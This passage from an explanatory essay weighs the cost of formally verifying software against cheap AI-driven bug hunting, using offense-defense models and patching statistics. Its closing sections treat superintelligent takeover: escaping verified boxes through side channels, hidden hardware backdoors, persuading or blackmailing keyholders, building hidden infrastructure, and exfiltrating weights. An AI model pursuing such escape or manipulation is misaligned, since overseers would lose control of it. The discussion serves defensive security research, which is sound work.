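e^(−10,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000) = e^(−10) ≈ 0.005%.

Paddy now finds about 1,000 bugs a year, but the chance that Brian has missed any of them is below 5%. Abundant automated search can therefore favor the defender, but only if Brian keeps his enormous lead in testing and someone repairs nearly a million bugs.

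Repairs are already a bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) has outside security firms check the flaws that Claude finds in open-source software and notify the maintainers, who have to write the fixes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in Anthropic's public list as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Anderson predicted a similar problem for Brian, who would send Microsoft so many reports that it would stop reading them.

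Searching costs little by comparison. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total, or under $20 per run and a few hundred dollars per finding. But an owner has to keep paying for searches, because a better model may find bugs that the previous one missed, as Anthropic's tests on old logic bugs showed.

### When does a proof pay for itself?

Suppose a program stays in use for T years and changes k times per year. The first proof costs F, and repairing it after each change costs m. Without a proof, the owner spends s per year on searching and patching that the proof would make unnecessary.

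There are N attackers, who each spend B a year. An attempt costs c, so together they make NB/c attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(NB/c).

A successful attack costs the owner L, and for simplicity there is at most one a year. If the program is proven, the chance is at most q, the probability of an exploitable false premise. The proof is worth its price if

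F/T + km + qL < s + PL.

The left side is the yearly cost with a proof, and the right side is the yearly cost without one. L covers only attacks that the theorem would exclude. It leaves out stolen passwords, for example, because they cost the owner the same with or without a proof.

Take a company whose service decodes pictures that customers send in. All the following numbers are invented. The first proof costs $200,000, the company uses the decoder for five years, and each of 20 changes a year costs $2,000 in proof repairs. Searching and patching would cost $30,000 a year, a successful attack would cost $500,000, and q is 1%. Ten attackers spend $10,000 each, and p is one in 100,000. With a proof, the company pays at most

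$40,000 + $40,000 + $5,000 = $85,000 a year.

Without one, its costs depend on the price of an attempt:

| Cost per attempt | Attempts a year | Chance of a successful attack | Yearly cost without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5,000 | 4.9% | $54,000 |
| $2 | 50,000 | 39% | $227,000 |
| $0.20 | 500,000 | 99% | $527,000 |

At $20 per attempt, the company does better without a proof. The two options cost the same at about $8.60, and at $2 the proof saves $142,000 a year.

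The company could try to search more than the attackers do, but just to match all ten it would have to spend as much as they do together, $100,000 a year, which is more than the proof costs. Cheaper attempts wouldn't lower that amount, because both sides could then search more for the same money. Twenty attackers would double it. The price of the proof doesn't depend on the number of attackers or the cost of an attempt.

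But cheap attacks don't make every proof worthwhile. Going without one costs at most s + L, which is what the company pays if attackers are certain to succeed. If a successful attack cost only $40,000, that maximum would be $70,000 a year, and the proof would never pay for itself. Nethermind, which sells proofs for blockchain software, admits that proving most software correct costs more than living with the uncertainty. It thinks proofs are most worthwhile for shared infrastructure, where losses can be very large. For example, thieves took about $128 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Balancer.

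### How changes turn one payment into many

In the worked case, five years of proof repairs cost $200,000, as much as the first proof. If the company instead changed its decoder 300 times a year, a little more than once every working day, repairs would cost $600,000 a year and bring the yearly cost of the proven decoder to $645,000. Without a proof, the company would pay only $530,000 a year, even if a successful attack were certain every year. In this example, the proof loses money above about 242 changes a year, however cheap attacks become.

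A proof can be the last patch that Galois promises only if nobody changes the code. According to the personal notes *formal verification goes mainstream 2026*, where code changed daily, engineers considered proofs too expensive to maintain except for high-value targets such as cryptographic algorithms. These algorithms are also good targets because they rarely change. A correct implementation of the cipher AES computes the same function today as it did in 2001.

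The effort needed to repair a proof after a code change varies widely. Klein and colleagues recorded it for several changes to seL4. One added a kernel call that carries out a short sequence of existing calls. It took a day to design and write, and updating the proof took less than a person-week. Another introduced capabilities that programs can use only once, to reply to a message. It affected less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. The change made the kernel create and delete capabilities in new places, which broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

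Proofs can need repair even if the program stays the same. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a process that combines tools for translating Rust into Lean, libraries of cryptographic specifications and two companies' AI provers. These parts develop separately and become incompatible, so engineers must spend time making them work together again.

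AI helps repair proofs. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. Claude repaired proofs, reused patterns from earlier ones and handled routine cases. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies, including one for reasoning about function calls that took two days.

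Owners can also reduce k by proving only the versions they release. A company that makes 300 changes a year but releases six versions needs six repairs, although each will be larger. If an AI system can write the whole proof cheaply, a repair never has to cost more than writing a new proof, so m is at most about F, and upkeep gets cheaper as first proofs do.

### From person-years to dollars

seL4 took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify, as Lim and colleagues recall. Kleppmann works this out as 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the proof would have cost $4 million, or about $460 per line. Hiring more people would have been difficult too, since Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

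Klein and colleagues attributed about nine of the 20 person-years to tools and libraries that other projects could use, and expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years. To reduce the effort further, the seL4 researchers developed Cogent, a programming language whose programs translate both into C and into a description suitable for proofs. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) estimates that writing seL4 in Cogent would have reduced the verification effort by between a third and a half.

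AI has saved much more labor. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that AI agents could now write most of a proof that took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a general-purpose coding agent proved every lemma it was given without expert intervention, including all of a collection in which earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

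Theorem reports the largest reduction in labor. It used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq to Lean and to verify the translation. This took about two person-days, roughly 1/350 of the estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. But nobody did the work by hand to check that estimate, textbook exercises are tidier than old C code, and person-days don't include the money spent on AI.

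For proofs about machine code, that bill is probably most of the cost. One proof from the project by Anthropic and Theorem has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, or some 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, which is 70 times the ratio for seL4. A ratio that high would have been unaffordable when people wrote the proofs. Now that a model writes them, the number of lines matters mainly because AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word.

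The cost per proof should fall as models become cheaper and more capable, and as projects share proofs. Suppose ten libraries use the same compression code. If proving that code costs D and proving the rest of each library costs R, ten separate proofs cost 10(D + R), while proving the shared code only once reduces the total to D + 10R. When D equals R, this saves 45%. Lim and colleagues list cheaper proof generation and reusing proofs of shared code among the improvements their project still needs.

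Theorem has estimated that going further would cost about $220,000 for OpenSSL and $134 million for 95% of the machine code in Nix, a very large collection of open-source software. The OpenSSL figure is about eleven times the cost of the search on OpenBSD, and the Nix figure is close to what thieves took from Balancer in a single attack.

Theorem sells verification, so it benefits if customers expect low prices. Its figures are also projections, and costs could be higher for difficult code, since Anthropic could not prove some of the targets it tried. The remaining 5% of Nix might be the hardest part to prove, and attackers could concentrate on it. Still, a proof of OpenSSL would cost less than seL4's did even if the estimates were several times too low, although the two theorems guarantee different things.

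### Specifications do not get cheaper as quickly

The price is low, but the guarantee is narrow because Anthropic and Theorem reused existing tests as specifications. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries and found that, on average, only 22% of a library's functions appear in the tests. For cJSON, a small library that reads a common data format, the figure is 6.5%.

Their own harnesses, which allow any legal sequence of calls, reach 89% on average. AI agents wrote them from the code and documentation, and people had to inspect them only lightly. So writing specifications can take less work too, at least if the goal is that a library never crashes. But theorems about these harnesses will take more work to prove.

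Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL because it offers more than 2,000 functions, and nobody could properly review a harness that covered them all. Suppose an expert needed one hour per function to check the rules for its use, at $150 an hour (both figures are invented). The review would cost at least $300,000, more than Theorem's estimate for the proofs.

The part that stays expensive limits the total saving. If specifications and their review account for a share a of a project's cost and everything else becomes x times cheaper, the new cost is

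a + (1 − a)/x

of the old one. If a is 10% and x is 100, the project becomes only about nine times cheaper, and no value of x can make it more than ten times cheaper. Even for the proofs about Signal by Chaudhuri and colleagues, a person still had to guide the writing of the specifications.

Early work on specifications can recover part of its cost by reducing later spending on searching and patching. Category Labs began verifying a rule about account balances in its blockchain when the rule existed only as a written design, and found mistakes before programmers had coded them.

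### Who should pay for shared libraries?

So far the company that pays for the proof has also suffered the losses from bugs, but with most software those losses fall on other people. Kleppmann calls bugs a negative externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Developers who would gain little from a proof have little reason to pay for one, even if their users would gain a great deal.

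Suppose 1,000 companies use the picture decoder and share the same total loss of $500,000, so each would lose $500 in a successful attack. When an attempt costs $2, a proof saves each company about $190 a year, so no single company would pay the proof's full cost of $80,000 a year. If every company contributed $80, each would come out about $110 ahead, but a company that let the others pay would do even better. The decoder's maintainer may be a volunteer who loses nothing in an attack. Wider use makes the proof a better investment for society because its price stays the same, but wider use does not by itself get anyone to pay for it.

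Anderson found a similar problem with cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a withdrawal had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in these three countries grew careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Making software companies liable for break-ins might likewise lead them to buy proofs for the libraries they use. Liability would work less well for free libraries, whose maintainers couldn't pay for the damage.

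Governments, foundations and large companies can also fund verification on everyone's behalf. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes two ways to invest. Funders could try to improve AI enough to verify projects of more than a million lines, which is risky but could achieve much more. Or they could pay for proofs of widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines, using tools that already exist or soon will. For these smaller projects, the essay recommends concrete adoption plans from the start, because users may not switch to the verified version.

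## Does proven software tip the balance toward defense?

A company can pay to have its image decoder formally verified and still have customer data stolen through its mail server. Whether proofs favor defenders therefore depends on what attackers can do instead, and on how each side's chances change as both spend more. Military strategists ask the same questions about armies, and they call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance. Irving's phrase "defence-dominant" comes from their vocabulary.

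### From armies to software

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the foundational article on the offense-defense balance in 1978. He asked whether money goes further when spent on attack or on defense and, separately, whether there is an advantage in striking first. Most later authors kept to the first question. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes a $3 million army to defeat a $1 million army, the balance is 3:1, and a higher ratio is better for the defender.

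If the proof's premises are true, an attacker cannot cause a buffer overflow in the repaired `store`, however much they spend, so the ratio is infinite. But this ratio applies only to one kind of attack on one function.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars tend to think cyberspace favors the offense, though they have no consensus. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that a balance exists only for a particular operation, with particular goals, between particular adversaries, and that it depends on what the result is worth to each side as well as what it costs. For example, Stuxnet, the malicious program the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iranian centrifuges, probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months. The attackers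 had to break into the computers and also learn how Iran's engineers ran the centrifuges, which engineers often don't write down.

Slayton attributes most failures of defense to poor management, and a proof cannot help an organization that never installs the proven version. Slayton also argues that attackers have an advantage because a complex system has too many flaws for defenders to find them all first. A proof removes that advantage for the class of flaws it rules out, since the proven version contains none of them.

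### When both sides search harder

The balance can also change with the amounts spent. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. Invaders go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.

Their model for software has N vulnerabilities. An attacker's effort A and a defender's effort D are measured in expected discoveries, and each side finds its vulnerabilities at random. The defender repairs what it finds, so the attacker can use only the ones the defender missed. Their expected number is

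min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

If both sides make the same effort x, up to N, this equals x(N − x)/N. It rises until x reaches N/2, because at first the two sides mostly find different vulnerabilities. It then falls to zero as the defender finds the rest. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

The table applies the formula to three versions of a program. The unproven version has 100 vulnerabilities. In the mixed version, proofs of some components rule out 60 of them, and both sides search for the other 40. In the fully proven version, proofs rule out all 100.

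| Effort by each side | Unproven | Mixed | Fully proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At an effort of 10, the mixed program is hardly safer than the unproven one, since an attacker with seven or eight usable vulnerabilities can do about as much as one with nine. The proofs matter more as effort grows. Defenders of the mixed program finish at an effort of 40 instead of 100, and the attacker never has more than 10 vulnerabilities to use, compared with 25. The fully proven program skips the dangerous middle stage altogether. (Its zeros assume that every premise is true. Otherwise the attacker may find something, which happens with a probability of at most q.)

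The model assumes that nobody adds new vulnerabilities during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools and so tend to find the same bugs, the defender benefits, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculations. The comparison also assumes that defenders keep up with attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that many companies may not invest in defense at all. If the attacker puts in an effort of 50 and the defender none, the attacker can use 50 vulnerabilities in the unproven program and 40 in the mixed one.

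### What it takes to repair everything

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (October 2026) asks when continued testing and repair are enough. It is about AI systems that malicious prompts can mislead, not about proven code, but its mathematics fits other systems with flaws. Three conditions are sufficient:

- in every round of testing, defenders have at least a chance ε of finding each remaining flaw;
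- they repair every flaw they find before the next round;
- no later change undoes a repair.

If there are N flaws at the start and nobody adds more, the probability that any remain after t rounds is at most

N(1 − ε)^t.

This tends to zero, but it can take a long time. With 1,000 flaws and an ε of 1%, the formula guarantees 99% confidence only after 1,146 rounds, or 22 years at one round a week.

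The paper shows that failed repairs only lengthen the wait, as long as they do not undo earlier repairs. If the system keeps growing, defenders eventually repair each flaw, but there may always be others. The paper calls its assumptions "the perfect scenario". The first condition is especially demanding, because it fails if there is even one flaw that the defenders' tools can never find. For 16 years, fuzzers had almost no chance of finding the flaw in FFmpeg.

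The paper also models attackers who decide whether an attack is worth the effort. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender first chooses a rate m of finding flaws and a rate μ of repairing them after a break-in. The attacker then chooses an effort a, which costs c per unit and finds flaws at the rate ra. The attacker wins the race to a flaw with probability ra/(ra + m), and can then use it for an average time of 1/μ, gaining v per unit of time. The expected profit is

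(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The first unit of effort is the most productive. For very small a, each unit gains about vr/(mμ) and costs c, so attacking doesn't pay if

mμ ≥ vr/c.

If AI cuts the attacker's effort to a tenth, the right side becomes ten times larger. The defender then has to find flaws ten times faster, repair them ten times faster, or do both about 3.2 times faster. A proof instead makes r zero for the exploits it excludes. The right side is then zero, and the defender doesn't have to search for flaws or repair them to stop those exploits, however little effort attacks take. But r is still above zero for any other part of the system that an attacker can use.

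### Going around the proof

Attackers who find that a component has been proven correct can turn to unproven software, a supplier, a stolen password or an employee. Germany's plan for invading France in 1940 similarly took advantage of a gap in French defenses. The Maginot Line strongly fortified part of France's eastern border but did not cover the border with Belgium.

Suppose a company has five programs that anyone on the internet can reach: a website, a mail server, a file server, a remote-login server and a video-meeting server. Any of them gives access to the company's data. An attacker tries all five and gets through each unproven program with probability 90% and each proven one with probability 1%, independently of the others. If k programs are proven, the attacker gets in with probability

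1 − 0.1^(5 − k) × 0.99^k.

| Programs proven | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.999% |
| 1 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 99.0% |
| 4 | 90.4% |
| 5 | 4.9% |

The first proof makes almost no difference, while the fifth lowers the attacker's chance of breaking in by more than 85 percentage points. A company that proved one program correct and then counted break-ins would wrongly conclude that proofs are useless.

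The fifth proof is also worth much less if there is a sixth way in. If the attacker can trick an employee into giving up a password with probability 50%, the chance of a break-in with all five programs proven is 52%, and no proof about the servers can lower it below 50%. To lower it further, the company would have to make stolen passwords less useful, for example by also requiring a physical key.

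Still, having to switch usually leaves attackers worse off. If they chose to exploit a flaw in the mail server rather than deceive an employee, that was presumably cheaper, safer or more profitable. Deceiving an employee gets them into one company, rather than the thousands that a flaw in a popular mail server can expose at once. In Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security expert Bruce Schneier expects attackers to move "up the stack", to users and to loopholes that designers never anticipated. He counts this as progress, although he notes that AI-generated fakes already make people easier to deceive.

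The table also assumes that every program can reach all the data. If the video-meeting server could reach only its own files, it would no longer count in the calculation, even if it were not formally verified.

### Can defenders win without proofs?

Many defenders hope to find and fix bugs faster than attackers can use them. Their best example is Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the browser's developers fixed 22 security bugs with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, and then 271 more that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about.)

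Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because experts could find bugs that machines couldn't. An attacker could spend months of expert work on a single bug, but defenders could not do that for the whole browser. This advantage disappears once machines can find everything that experts can. Mozilla has seen no bug from the AI model that an elite researcher could not have found, and concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. If so, Firefox would be well past the peak in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

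This approach needs no specification, works on old code without changes, and can find violations of rules that nobody would have thought to specify.

Researchers have long disputed whether the supply of bugs runs out. According to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), Eric Rescorla found that people kept discovering flaws in two web servers at a roughly constant rate, and concluded that fixing them may not improve security much. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD over seven and a half years and found that reports of flaws in its original code became less frequent, although the median flaw survived at least 2.6 years. Rice's theorem doesn't establish how many bugs a particular program has, so it doesn't support the inference some have drawn from it, that undiscovered flaws are "essentially unlimited in practice".

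New code is a more serious problem. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the number U of undiscovered flaws in a program that keeps changing. If programmers add η flaws a year, and people discover each existing flaw at a rate d, then, leaving out flaws that disappear for other reasons,

dU/dt = η − dU.

The number of undiscovered flaws settles at U = η/d, where flaws are discovered as fast as they are added. If programmers add 200 flaws a year and d is 0.5, the number settles at 400. AI that makes discovery ten times faster reduces this to 40. But developers still have to repair 200 flaws every year, for as long as new code adds flaws at that rate. To reduce the number of repairs, they have to catch flaws before release. Schneier expects AI tools to do this as a normal part of programming.

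Repairs also take time to reach users, and an update can show attackers where the flaw was. If 200 repairs a year take an average of two weeks to reach a computer, that computer has about eight known, unrepaired flaws at any time (200 × 2/52). If they take one day, the average number of such flaws is about 0.5. Faster discovery doesn't shorten this delay. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the shortage of people to check reports and write repairs is most acute in open-source projects. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which models the growing number of attackers who target each unrepaired flaw, treats discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. Even if patching is fast enough, attackers can multiply faster than defenders discover flaws.

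In Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Schneier agrees with Mozilla, provided defenders can write fixes and get them to users quickly. Browsers nearly meet this condition, so Mozilla's view could hold for Firefox but not for most software. Even Mozilla must stay ahead of attackers, since a better model may find more bugs. Mozilla also warns that programs written largely by AI could become too complicated for people to understand, and that their bugs could then become harder to find as fast as bug-finding tools improve.

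### Devices that nobody updates

Pessimists reply that proofs and quick repairs matter little while so much old software is still in use. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), Schneier and Barath Raghavan point to cars, refrigerators, electrical transformers, and old banking and airline systems. Flaws in household devices and industrial equipment are often easy to find but hard or impossible to repair. Schneier and Raghavan expect defenders to win "eventually, probably", perhaps after a few years of constant attacks.

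Operators of such systems are also slow to use AI for defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools because they have no standard way to assure the tools' quality, while attackers don't have this concern. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents can be effective without being expert hackers, so attackers don't need much skill either.

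Proven software can't protect an installed device that doesn't get updates, because installing the software requires an update. Suppose a type of device lasts 15 years, the devices in use are evenly spread in age, and every new one runs proven software from today. In ten years, a third of the devices in use would still be old ones, so "a few years" looks optimistic for such equipment.

But owners don't have to wait for every device to wear out. Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting equipment that nobody can repair behind a restrictive, constantly updated firewall. One firewall can protect a hundred old machines in a factory, and a simple one may be small enough to prove correct. The firewall still has to let some messages through, though, and a machine may parse a message differently from the firewall, as in the example of the filter and the server.

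Proofs are also especially useful for new devices that nobody will update. Take a thermostat with ten exploitable flaws, and suppose that attackers have a 5% chance of discovering each one in any given year. Over 15 years, the chance that they discover at least one is

1 − 0.95^(10 × 15) ≈ 99.95%.

If the manufacturer finds and repairs nine of the ten flaws before selling the thermostat, the chance is still 54%. If a proof rules out all ten, and the probability that one of its premises is false is 1%, the chance is at most 1%.

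## Would proven infrastructure hold against a superintelligent attacker?

The thermostat's 1% holds even if attackers' tools become far better. Some researchers expect proofs to stop even a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. They think proofs would be the only barrier such a system could not get past if it tried to seize computers, laboratories or weapons.

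Tegmark and Omohundro made the strongest version of the claim that proven infrastructure would hold against a superintelligent attacker in 2023. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something impossible, so they consider proofs the only path to guaranteed control. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says "provable" here means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. This goes far beyond ruling out buffer overflows and requires proofs about machines as well as code.

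### From proven code to proven machines

The plan starts with proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The check doesn't require trusting the author, so even a hostile superintelligence could write both the program and the proof. People would keep control of the specification and the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker written in only 300 lines of Python.

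Someone who altered the computer could make it skip the check, so the plan also needs provably compliant hardware. This means devices whose physical behavior provably meets a specification, such as a lock that opens only for the right key or a graphics processor that runs only programs with acceptable proofs.

Such hardware could enforce provable contracts, which are precise conditions that a device checks before it acts. For example, terrorists might use an AI system to design a virus, order it from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Under the plan, the design software, the laboratory's DNA synthesizer and the drones would each not operate without a proof that the action is safe. Other contracts would control changes to these ones, for instance by requiring a vote. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro recommends provable contracts over laws that rely on liability, partly because powerful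 AI systems could hide where they came from.

An attacker could still open a device and rewire it, so the plan puts sensitive hardware in an enclosure with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its cryptographic keys. A laboratory could similarly destroy dangerous material. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof, based on a physical model of the device, that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. They acknowledge that enough energy can destroy any device. Attackers might also set off the sensors to make the device erase its keys and stop working.

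### The dispute between Dickson and Omohundro

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules from which to prove that a device is safe.

Omohundro replied that physicists do know the relevant laws. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything at energies below about 10^11 electronvolts, more than ten billion times the energy of a chemical bond. Engineers also use tested models and design rules for each kind of device, and researchers have begun to write some of these models in Lean.

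Omohundro may well be right about the fundamental laws, but to prove something about a chip, someone would have to derive from those laws how billions of transistors behave together, and nobody can do that calculation. Engineers instead use approximations that have worked in experiments, and they add safety margins for what the approximations leave out. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. The more immediate danger is that an approximation is wrong even under current physics, as the Rowhammer attack showed for the usual model of memory.

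Dickson's second objection is that the people who must measure and maintain real devices make mistakes. A proof that an enclosure detects drilling applies only to the enclosure as designed. If a sensor corrodes or a technician installs the wrong replacement, premise 2 of the argument for proofs is false. Software is much easier to check, because a cryptographic hash reveals a change to even one bit of a program, and physical objects have no equivalent. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors, which helps if one fails but not if an attacker can deceive them all.

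The third objection, from Dickson, is that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies, with about 36 trillion cells each, for years. Omohundro answered that nobody had proposed this. He said a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesizer would provably refuse all others. A commenter under Dickson's post also called the objection a straw man. But Dickson had some reason to read the plan this way, since the 2023 paper describes design software that accepts only designs "provably safe for humans".

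With a list of permitted sequences, most of the problem becomes one of software. The synthesizer shows which parts do not:

| Statement | What a proof would have to model | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The synthesizer's program accepts only listed sequences | The program and its processor's instructions | Current methods can prove this |
| Nobody can make the synthesizer produce an unlisted sequence by opening it | Materials, sensors and every tool an attacker might use | No such proof exists |
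| The listed sequences are harmless | Human biology | Out of reach, so a board has to judge |

With the list in place, researchers could not make a new medicine until the board had approved its sequence. A superintelligence might also design a harmful sequence that looks harmless to the board.

Omohundro's later explanations emphasize gatekeepers. An AI system may run any computation, but a gatekeeper lets it act only if it supplies a proof that the action meets a specification. This avoids having to prove anything about the AI system itself, which nobody knows how to do for a large neural network.

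A gatekeeper can check that a program stays within its permissions, but it is much harder to check that the program does no harm to other systems. Suppose an AI system submits a program that sends ordinary requests to other companies' databases, and one sequence of requests triggers an unknown bug in an old database server and deletes its records. To rule this out, the gatekeeper would need a model of every server the program might contact, including its bugs. The difficulty comes from having to model other systems, not from physics. Proving that the program itself withstands attack requires a model of only that program.

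### What greater intelligence would add

A superintelligence would need far fewer attempts than a human attacker to bring its chance of success close to q, the probability that some premise is false in a way the attacker could exploit. Its q could also be higher, because it could exploit false premises that no human could.

Defenders would struggle to measure this difference. Suppose a device has an 8% chance of a flaw that human testers could find and a separate 2% chance of a flaw that only a superintelligence could find. Against the superintelligence, q is then 10%. If the testers would find a flaw of the first kind 90% of the time, but they find nothing, Bayes' rule lowers q to

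(10% − 7.2%) / (100% − 7.2%) ≈ 3.0%.

Even perfect human testing would lower it only to 2% / 92%, or about 2.2%. Defenders could ask an equally capable AI system to look for the flaws that human testing would miss, but they would have to trust it to report what it found. With a proof checker, defenders don't need to trust a proof's author, but no such checker exists for reports about whether a chip matches its model.

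Some of the flaws could be physical effects that nobody has thought to model, as Rowhammer once was. A superintelligence could also create such effects if it influenced how a chip was made. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a hidden capacitor that researchers added to a chip design. Each time a rare instruction runs, the capacitor charges a little, and once it is full, it opens a backdoor. A proof about the chip's intended logic would still be valid, because the capacitor isn't part of that logic. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend protected factories and chips that are easy to inspect, but these measures would need proofs or trusted people of their own.

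A superintelligence could also manipulate people. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to be able to do this through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they warn that giving power to small groups makes those groups targets. They would therefore use contracts to determine what is allowed. But people must still write the contracts and be able to change them.

Suppose changing a contract requires votes from three of five keyholders. The attacker approaches all five and has the same independent chance of persuading each. In the last column, anyone who refuses raises an alarm that stops the attack, so the attacker approaches only three keyholders and has to persuade them all.

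| Chance of persuading one person | One keyholder | Three of five | Three of five, with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 73% |

Voting protects against a mediocre persuader, but it helps an excellent one, who can succeed despite two refusals. The alarm helps the defenders in both cases, though not enough against the excellent persuader. Even software that enforces the vote and the alarm perfectly doesn't change the probabilities in the first column.

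A superintelligence might also avoid the proven infrastructure, for example by building its own computers and factories in a hidden place. When a commenter raised this, Omohundro agreed that the problem was potentially huge. His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that is in place the most dangerous.

### One layer among several

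Quinn Dougherty, who promotes formal methods for AI security, makes a weaker claim, comparing security to a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which every slice has holes but few holes line up through the whole stack. A proof can eliminate mismatches between a program and its specification, but the specification may still not match the world, and side channels remain open. A system with proven parts therefore still needs other defenses.

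Dougherty thinks an arbitrarily powerful superintelligence could probably escape from a formally verified box through a side channel. But AI systems may become superhuman at writing proofs before they become that dangerous. In the meantime, verified boxes could contain AI systems that are very capable but cannot yet find such an escape. Hardened infrastructure could also slow an attempted takeover, even if it could not prevent one. This would justify spending more to harden power grids, for example, than the threat from ordinary attackers would justify.

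Omohundro told Dougherty that he would rather try to close the gap between a specification and the world than fully embrace layered defense. The record so far favors Dougherty, because the attacks on proven systems described earlier went through specifications, unproven code, checkers or hardware, and nobody has shown how to close all these routes at once.

Layers of defense work best if they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if all three run on the same type of processor, an attacker who exploits a flaw in it may defeat them all at once. A proven program combined with a cable that physically carries data in only one direction is therefore a better defense than two proven programs on one chip.

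### What people are trying to build

Current projects mostly aim to stop human attackers and the AI systems of the next few years. A broad agenda for AI security appeared in July 2026. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. These participants ranked formal verification ninth in importance among ways to improve AI security. The agenda considers it feasible to secure a substantial part of the vulnerable software, partly because AI can now write the proofs, but says that verification cannot eliminate all risks. (One of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could benefit this company.)

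One of its proposals is a network that provably limits how much data an AI system can send out. If a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, take up one terabyte and the network allows one gigabyte a day, copying them would take 1,000 days. This is a good use of a proof because the specification is short and greater intelligence doesn't change the arithmetic. But the limit covers only data that passes through the network, and a thief may not need every byte. Gekker and colleagues warn that someone could train a similar model on the original's answers, which must leave the network for anyone to use them.

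The participants ranked a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth. The module would store the weights and do all computation with them inside a sealed device. It would have no operating system and accept only a few kinds of request, so its hardware might be simple enough to verify, unlike an ordinary processor with billions of transistors. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the best-equipped governments would take 18 months to four years to develop. The complete module is probably several years from production.

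*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute RAND, is more optimistic and says that builders could start today. It proposes data centers that would protect trained models from the most advanced nation-states. They would be divided into partitions that communicate through formally verified protocols and through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The two timetables are compatible because RAND's design restricts who can physically reach the machines, while the module has to withstand an attacker who has it on a workbench. The data centers would also have few outside connections and fixed software, so the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects but not for general use.

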